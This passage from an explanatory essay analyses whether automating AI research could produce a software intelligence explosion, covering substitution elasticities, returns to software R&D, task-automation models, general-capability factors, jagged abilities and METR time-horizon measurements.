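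The AI Futures Model allows for a taste-only singularity because it assumes that better judgment can keep multiplying the value of a fixed number of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement in judgment into that model, using parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the probability of such a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that judgment improves as fast in frontier research as on problems that need only one chip.

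### How could researchers measure σ directly?

The most direct method would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues included this experiment in a September 2026 list of data they wanted from AI companies, but noted that it is expensive. A year earlier, Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomized trials. No company appears to have published one as of late 2026.

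Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as the cheapest alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But doubling one input has a similar effect at very different values of σ, so few managers could estimate the effect precisely enough to distinguish those values.

They also suggest using AI labor in the experiment instead of human labor, which would be cheaper and allow much larger changes in the amount of labor. A thousandfold increase in labor raises output 4.9-fold at a σ of 0.71 and 32-fold at a σ of 1, a difference that would be easy to detect. But Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that AI agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping. An experiment might then show little benefit from more AI labor because the agents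 lacked a skill, not because they lacked compute.

Two experiments from 2026 give partial evidence on whether AI systems can replace computing power with more thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 thought while keeping its chip time limit at 40 hours. Its compute efficiency was 0.58 times the best expert's at the lowest setting, 0.97 times at the medium one and 1.29 times at the highest. Having it continue thinking while its experiments ran raised its efficiency by a further factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an AI system that planned its research before testing made 112 attempts on six problems, compared with 158 for another method with the same token budget (the amount of text the AI may process). Its results were comparable to the other method's or better.

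To estimate σ, researchers would have to test different amounts of thinking in combination with different amounts of compute. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, could be a starting point because it lets experimenters change an agent's total budget while keeping the problem and the evaluation the same. They would also need to control how much the agent thinks separately from that budget. The result would still apply only to small models. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether software improvements work at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

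## How much of AI research must be automated before progress sustains itself?

Even if a lab had all the computing power it could use, the amount of thinking it could do would still limit its research, and AI may take over only part of that thinking. If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly, people still need as long as before for the other 10%, so the lab finishes at most ten times as fast. If AI does half the work, the lab finishes at most twice as fast. These limits follow from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science for how much faster a system gets when only some of its parts speed up.

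Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. A lab can often change the mix, for instance by having AI run many more analyses for each hypothesis that a person thinks up. If α is the automated share of tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, unlimited AI labor multiplies research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling on partial automation in Davidson's takeoff model, applied to research. At σ = 0 it reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is the square of Amdahl's limit, so automating 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks gives ceilings of 4, 100 and 10,000.

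### Is it better for AI to be brilliant or broad?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) separates the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how strongly tasks bottleneck one another. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and machines of all kinds, including microscopes and particle accelerators, do half of all research tasks and receive a third of research spending.

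| Change | Research speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for the half of those tasks that AI can do | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every human task at their present productivity | 2.25 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

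Automating more tasks and making machines more productive each achieve little without the other. To speed research up tenfold, machines must take over at least about half of the tasks humans do, however productive the machines are. If they take over 60% of those tasks, they must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but if they take over 80%, a tenfold increase is enough. The ceiling of 225 is higher than the 100 above because machines already do some of the work at the start.

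Benjamin Jones supports a σ of 0.5 with a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below one in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. These fields are closer to research than Oberfield and Raval's factories are, but the estimates come from differences between people who worked together. They therefore measure how well one colleague makes up for another, and σ between tasks may differ.

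He also cites Amdahl's law as an example of σ = 0.5, although the ceiling formula reduces to that law at σ = 0. In Amdahl's law, σ is 0.5 if the inputs are the speeds of a project's parts, and 0 if they are the amounts of work on each part, which the project needs in fixed proportions. The inputs in his model are amounts of work, so Amdahl's law would lower the ceiling from 225 to 15, which supports stronger bottlenecks than he assumes.

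As further evidence, he notes that a computer can do a regression in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. The same could happen in AI research if AI became superb only at writing code.

### When does faster research keep getting faster?

A ceiling on research speed when a given share of the work is automated doesn't show whether faster research leads to further acceleration. Better AI supplies more research labor, but improvements also get harder to find.

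The usual way to compare these effects is to estimate the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and a doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. Progress therefore accelerates if the returns are above one and slows if they are below one.

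Published estimates of the returns to software R&D fall both above and below one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new methods for estimating these returns. Erdil and colleagues estimated them for chess programs in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill did so for language models and computer vision. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) started with an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it to fit fully automated AI research.

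| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, adjusted by Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Their alternative figures, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget, imply returns of about 0.96 for language models.

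Forethought's estimate of 1.2 also depends on a series of judgments. The calculation starts with returns of 1.4 in computer vision and doubles them because more efficient training also produces smarter AI. Improvements made after training raise the figure to 4. A fixed supply of compute for experiments lowers it to 3, and the loss of ideas that work only on ever larger hardware lowers it to 1.7. The last step lowers it to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Reasonable changes to one or two of these steps could put the estimate well below 1 or above 2.

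Even below the threshold, software progress could be much faster for the first year after full automation. Forethought's median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, so that efficiency doubles every 11 days instead of every three months. If the returns are exactly one, that pace continues. If they are 0.6, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last under Forethought's median assumptions, ignoring any final limit on efficiency. The first year would still contain about 13 doublings instead of the usual four, so a lab could make three years of software progress in one year even as progress slowed.

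### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

These estimates start from the point at which AI does all the research. Tadepalli models the period before that point, which AI never quite reaches in the model. A lab has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips to run AI researchers. Better AI technology increases both capability (the share of research tasks that are automated) and efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks). More research improves the technology, with diminishing returns.

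Research output cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labor, or the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. I calculated output from Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61, setting the output of human researchers alone to 1.

| AI labor relative to human staff | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
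| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When half the tasks are automated, increasing AI labor from 100 to 10,000 times the human staff gains the lab almost nothing, because people can't keep up with the other half. When AI labor is ten times the human staff, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% doesn't help either, because the lab is short of workers rather than skills and only spreads the same workers over more tasks.

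Sustained progress requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans become the bottleneck, as in the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the number of AI workers stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, which in standard growth models supplies the extra researchers that harder problems require.

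This leads to two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Each time total research effort doubles, AI labor must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by human tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings in AI labor the "efficiency returns" and the number of doublings in the ceiling the "capability returns". The lower of the two eventually determines whether progress accelerates.

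Whether progress sustains itself depends on how quickly the human share of research tasks keeps shrinking, not on reaching a particular level of automation. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.61, the ceiling on research output doubles when the share of tasks that only people can do falls by 24%. That share has to fall by 38% if σ is 0.3, and by half if σ is 0. A lab that has automated 60% of its research may therefore sustain its progress if automation is advancing quickly, while a lab that has automated 95% but can't automate the rest will not.

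### From task length to the automated share

Nobody outside the labs has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate to infer how fast the automated share is growing.

The inference assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none above it. Tadepalli then needs to know how research hours are divided among short and long tasks, and assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T shrinks as a power of T:

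share of hours in tasks longer than T ∝ T^(−k)

Under this rule, each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, which is 60% with Tadepalli's k of 1.31. If people still do half of all research, one doubling reduces their share to 20%, and a second reduces it to 8%.

In METR's data, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth comes from better software and the rest from more training compute, which would not be available in an explosion on fixed hardware. Software alone would double the horizon roughly every 285 days. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at the leading labs, which has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort cuts the human share of tasks to about two fifths of what it was, which raises the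 ceiling 11-fold.

The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli combines four estimates and calculates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew almost as fast, so the efficiency returns are only 1.07. At returns that low, each doubling of research effort would eventually make technology grow only about 5% faster, so an acceleration would build up slowly.

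### What a 49% result means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations, so a shortage of AI labor is a more likely obstacle than tasks that AI can't do.

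The 49% is a share of simulations, not the probability of an explosion, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. The inputs also come from years when people did nearly all the research.

The pace of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Three of the four estimates behind it lie between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which excludes improvements that help more as training runs grow, is only about 9% a year. This low figure may be the relevant one if hardware is fixed, and using it alone would reduce efficiency returns to 0.1. Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and data need not keep improving at the same rate once AI does the research.

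The estimate depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. If their work drove the same efficiency gains, the returns would be about 4.4. The leading labs borrow ideas from outside, so the right figure could lie anywhere between this estimate and the one based on those labs alone.

The model also leaves out experiments, which is another reason not to read the 49% as a forecast. Its compute only runs AI researchers, who never have to wait for chips to test an idea. Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce experimental compute would lower Tadepalli's efficiency returns by two thirds, to about 0.36, far below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu's results on σ between research labor and compute conflict, so the right correction could be smaller or larger.

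The model also rules out the taste-only singularity of the AI Futures Model, because it counts superhuman taste as just a gain in efficiency.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) accounts for just 2% of the uncertainty. Capability returns usually exceed one even when σ is low, and efficiency is usually the tighter limit. If Tadepalli's method is sound, the dispute about weak links in research matters less than how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

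### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long-run path of progress. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. In their basic model, better algorithms have a direct effect, usually making further improvements harder to find, and an indirect effect, producing more capable AI that helps with research.

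Suppose algorithms improve by 1%. This directly raises the amount of progress made each year by only 0.3%, because the remaining ideas are harder. The better algorithms also make AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 1.2% to research progress, so the indirect effect is another 0.6%. Yearly progress therefore rises by 0.9% in total, but it would have to rise by 1% to keep the growth rate steady and by more than 1% for a self-sustaining acceleration.

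One estimate, based on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, is that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of only about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, but the effect has been growing. The calculation is rough. METR (2026), where two of the estimate's coauthors work, describes the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the chain and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

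The two results are compatible. While people still do most of the research, extra AI labor has a limited effect on the total, even if the automated share is growing fast enough for progress to accelerate later.

Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might affect only narrow capabilities. AI could become much better at the kinds of optimization that improve AI, but improve much less at other valuable work. Progress could then sustain itself inside the labs with little effect on the rest of the economy.

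The time between one generation of AI and the next also limits how fast progress can feed back on itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software feedback can be quick, because a lab can put an improved AI to work almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture. But the interval is never zero, and Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capabilities can't become infinite in finite time unless it shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each generation takes at least a month, a year contains no more than 12 of them, however large each improvement is.

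Ord also notes that most of these models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Since AI could also improve its own intelligence, Ord regards these models as something of a lower bound. However, the bound applies only to the effect of thinking, and actual progress could still fall below it if experiments are scarce.

### The apple-picking model

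In Tadepalli's model, once AI can do a task, it keeps contributing to every later project. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that AI uses up the improvements it can find. They compare an AI agent to a cheap robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

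λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high branches, where only people pick.

In an invented example, agents can reach 60% of the possible improvements to an algorithm and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. A lab that spends $1 million on people finds few improvements, but before spending reaches $10 million, people have found more than agents would have for the same money.

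| Total spending | Left after people only | Left after agents only | Left after the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| $5 million | 61% | 40% | 35% |
| $10 million | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| $20 million | 14% | 40% | 8% |

The best plan is to spend the first $2.6 million on agents and the rest on people. The agents save a lot of money, but they don't help people find the remaining improvements any faster. A second team of identical agents would add almost nothing.

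Each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, followed by a return to the human pace until the next generation arrives. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like a smooth trend. For progress to continue without people, each doubling of AI's time horizon must let it find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond AI's current reach. A dense cluster of them could start an explosion, which could still stop if there is a gap further on.

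Cunningham and Shetty's main evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The deepest ideas came from people. One of these, Muon, is a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. AI helped with four recent improvements. The two that Cunningham and Shetty describe used standard programming techniques and cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

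The comparison makes AI look somewhat worse than it was. Muon appeared in October 2024, when much larger savings were still available than in 2026. Some of the biggest human gains were also shallow, since contestants saved about 30% by importing existing software.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar test called autoresearch. An agent spent about two days trying to improve the training of a small model, using training runs of roughly five minutes each. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked together and shortened training by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to existing settings, and one kind was a change of random seed.

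From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could make as much progress on a well-studied optimization problem as a professional makes in a week to a month before they stopped finding improvements. That estimate is out of date because AI has become much stronger since then. The evidence on depth has changed less. In Jaffe and Sherburn's more recent test, neither AI nor the human experts produced a new component, but the test may have been too short to show who can find the harder improvements.

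Some research work fits the apple-picking model and some fits Tadepalli's. A lab can find the best learning rate for a given training method only once, but it has to write and debug code for every experiment. Discoveries also create new easy work, because a new method like Muon has new settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty's equation leaves out this new work. If discoveries create it often, AI speeds up research continuously, but the speedup is still only proportional to how often someone makes a deep discovery.

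### Does a longer time horizon unlock every kind of task?

In the apple-picking model, AI may be able to find one improvement but not another that would take people just as long to find. Tadepalli's inference from time horizons instead assumes that if AI can do a 20-hour programming task, it can also do a 20-hour task of deciding which research direction to pursue. This is the weakest assumption in the calculation, and the high capability returns depend on it.

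METR's tasks give this claim little support, because they were designed to be easy to score. METR rates each task on 16 features that make real work messy. The average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. The tasks have clear goals and need little background knowledge, unlike much of the work that people still do in AI research.

The tasks are also short. Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks for which METR measured how long people took, and estimates k from only the 15 that took more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. The capability returns then fall from 3.45 to about 1.4.

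Tadepalli's formula can also show how far AI's progress on one kind of research can lag before it stops an explosion. Suppose AI's time horizon grows more slowly for judging research directions than for programming. Eventually, almost all the tasks left to people will be of the slower kind, and the capability returns will depend only on the slower trend. The table gives the longest doubling time at which the capability condition still holds, assuming that the slower kind has the same distribution of task lengths and gets the same share of its progress from software.

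| σ between tasks | k = 1.31 | k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 452 days | 180 days |
| 0.3 | 252 days | 100 days |
| 0 | 176 days | 70 days |

In Tadepalli's baseline, the hardest essential kind of research would not be the obstacle even if it improved at less than a third of the measured pace, with a horizon that doubles every 15 months. With the lower k and a σ of 0.3, even METR's trend for tidy tasks, a doubling every 131 days, is too slow. So σ matters a great deal once capabilities can improve at different rates, although it hardly mattered in the simulations. If some essential kind of research doesn't improve at all, no value of σ below one allows an explosion. The speedup then stops at a ceiling set by the remaining tasks, though that ceiling may be high.

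## Do AI capabilities improve together or unevenly?

In Tadepalli's model, an essential kind of research can lag far behind programming without stopping an explosion, as long as it keeps improving. How likely it is to keep improving depends on how closely AI's abilities are linked. If a single underlying factor lifts all of them at the same rate, AI gets twice as good at choosing experiments whenever it gets twice as good at programming. The elasticity of substitution (σ) would then matter much less, because a CES function doubles when all its inputs double, whatever the value of σ. If abilities improve separately, the weakest can fall ever further behind, and σ determines how much that slows research.

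### How much does one factor explain?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain this. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, then searching for the single dimension that explains the most variation in scores between models.

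*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor across 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across ten popular benchmarks. The share of variation explained by one factor is highest in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and lowest in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In people, it is typically 40% to 60%.

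| Analysis | AI models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, without the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about half |

The result depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers several years will show a strong common factor even if developers improved each ability separately. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the common factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover only knowledge, math, science and coding. Epoch AI's are more varied and include operating a computer, understanding video and playing a factory-building game.

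A narrow set of tests can also make the factor look more general than it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, adding more of them would reveal little about other abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues used a different set of tests on 29 models and found three correlated factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

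Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The later figure comes from just four models. Krakauer also finds that once the common factor is removed, scores on different benchmarks tend to move in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems, because a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

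Even if one factor explained all the variation, that wouldn't prove that weak abilities improve as fast as strong ones. These analyses usually rescale each benchmark to have the same average and spread, which can hide differences in how fast scores rise. Two abilities can be perfectly correlated while one improves ten times as fast as the other. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 points a year on competition math, although MMLU also had less room to rise.

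### Models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave every model a single capability number. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model with capability C scores as follows on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise with capability, and is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

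The scale also predicts METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But Epoch AI notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which helps explain high correlations with time horizons.

Even if a single scale perfectly describes AI abilities, one of them can be a weak link for years. The best models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on that scale. Suppose AI scores 50% on a programming benchmark, a research judgment benchmark is two units harder, and both have a slope of 2. A year later, the programming score has risen to 75%, but the judgment score has risen only from 2% to 5%. AI reaches 50% on judgment after 3.6 years. The scale does imply that the weak link will eventually catch up, as compute-centric takeoff models assume.

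The formula works less well where developers have different priorities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Epoch AI found the same split in its own analysis. The largest component after general capability was only borderline significant, but models scored high on it if they did relatively well on computer use and office tasks and relatively poorly on vision and advanced math. The top five were all Claude models, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

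### Why do scores rise together?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why AI capabilities improve together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

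The difference matters for takeoff because an AI that gets better at programming in a deep world also gets better at judging research, even if nobody trains it to. In a contingent world, its judgment improves only if developers can find data and training methods for it, which is harder than finding them for code.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced math. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for it, as is an experiment on reading analog clocks that VentureBeat describes. After training on 5,000 artificial clock images, models improved only on familiar designs and still failed on distorted dials or thinner hands. But a purely contingent world is hard to reconcile with the early success of language models, which learned to predict ordinary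 web text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks. The truth is probably a mixture in which abilities that share methods and data improve together and others need their own investment.

### Which gaps have closed?

Writers often call AI's abilities "jagged". The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment where AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Gans stresses in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that this unevenness is local and hard to see in advance. A small change in a question's wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

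A standard example compares math with telling the time. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet the best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The Decoder reported that the best score was 13.3% when the clock test came out in September 2025, so this weakness shrank quickly, as did several others. The other figures in the table come from VentureBeat's account of the Stanford report.

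| Test | Earlier best score | Score in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Reading analog clocks (ClockBench) | 13% (September 2025) | 50% |
| Completing tasks on websites (WebArena) | 15% (2023) | 74% |
| Machine learning engineering (MLE-bench) | 17% (2024) | about 65% |
| Cybersecurity problems (Cybench) | 15% (2024) | 93% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 60% (a year earlier) | nearly 100% |

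Someone had turned each of these weaknesses into a test with clear answers, and developers can train for such tests. The table is good evidence that known, measurable gaps rarely last long, but weaker evidence about gaps that are hard to measure.

By late 2026, the gaps that stood out were mostly of that kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick writes that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and he thinks the result would have taken people months to make. But the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. The AI also interpreted poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

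METR found a similar divide in work closer to AI research. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In OpenAI's records, success rates also differ widely between types of research task.

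These results show that AI's judgment lags, but not how fast it is improving, which matters more for takeoff than the present gap. A count of useful evaluations would stay at zero even as AI's designs went from hopeless to nearly good enough.

Unreliability is another weakness that ordinary scores can hide. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam asks models easy questions many times. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that each of the top twelve models solved at least 99.3% of the question families at least once. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved only about 92% of the families every time.

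Evidence of a common factor and evidence of jaggedness can both be right. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a range of AI systems and found that better systems were generally better across all eight, but mostly had the same relative strengths and weaknesses as the others. Language and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities in most systems, and planning actions and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. If this pattern also holds over time, AI's current weak links will improve but remain its weak links for a while.

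### How the choice of average builds in an answer

Summarizing a jagged profile in one number requires deciding how much a strength can make up for a weakness. An AI that scores 90 on three abilities and 10 on a fourth gets 70 if the scores are averaged, but 10 if only the weakest ability counts. The generalized mean, which includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, is the CES function with equal weights. Its exponent is usually written p instead of r, so the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − p).

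| Average | p | σ | Score | If the three strong abilities reach 100 | If the weak ability reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | infinite | 70 | 78 | 73 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 52 | 56 | 62 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 30 | 31 | 48 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Perfecting the strong abilities looks better under the arithmetic mean, but working on the weak one is better under any of the others.

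*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models by the arithmetic mean of their results on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in math and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero at storing new long-term memories.

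Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with their method of adding up scores for different capabilities. They acknowledge that an AI with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposed the generalized mean instead. GPT-5 scores 58% with the arithmetic mean (Fourati uses a slightly different total), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati's overall score averages the results for all exponents p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean), which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

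The 16% is partly an artifact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%. Fourati also chose a range of p that corresponds to σ from 0.5 to infinity, which excludes the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks. In support of the measure, Fourati points out that its result of 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and an easier reasoning test would have favored the arithmetic mean.

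GPT-5's score would round to zero at the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses between research tasks, yet people found the model useful. One reason for the mismatch is that the score measures abilities rather than tasks, and many tasks don't require new long-term memories. Users can also work around the weak memory by putting an entire codebase into the text the model reads. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The same AI could therefore be excellent at an hour of programming and poor at a month-long research project, and a single average of its abilities would not show the difference.

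## Why do AI agents fail at long tasks?

An AI that programs well for an hour but does poorly on a month of research may lack the memory for the longer task, or it may just have more chances to make mistakes. If each step carries a small risk of error, general gains in reliability steadily lengthen the tasks AI can do. But if long tasks require a skill the AI lacks, such as memory, those gains help only until that skill is the last obstacle.

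### How METR measures the length of tasks

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task in its test set, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the scores:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, a is higher for more capable AIs, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

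The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The people METR tests know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

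Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

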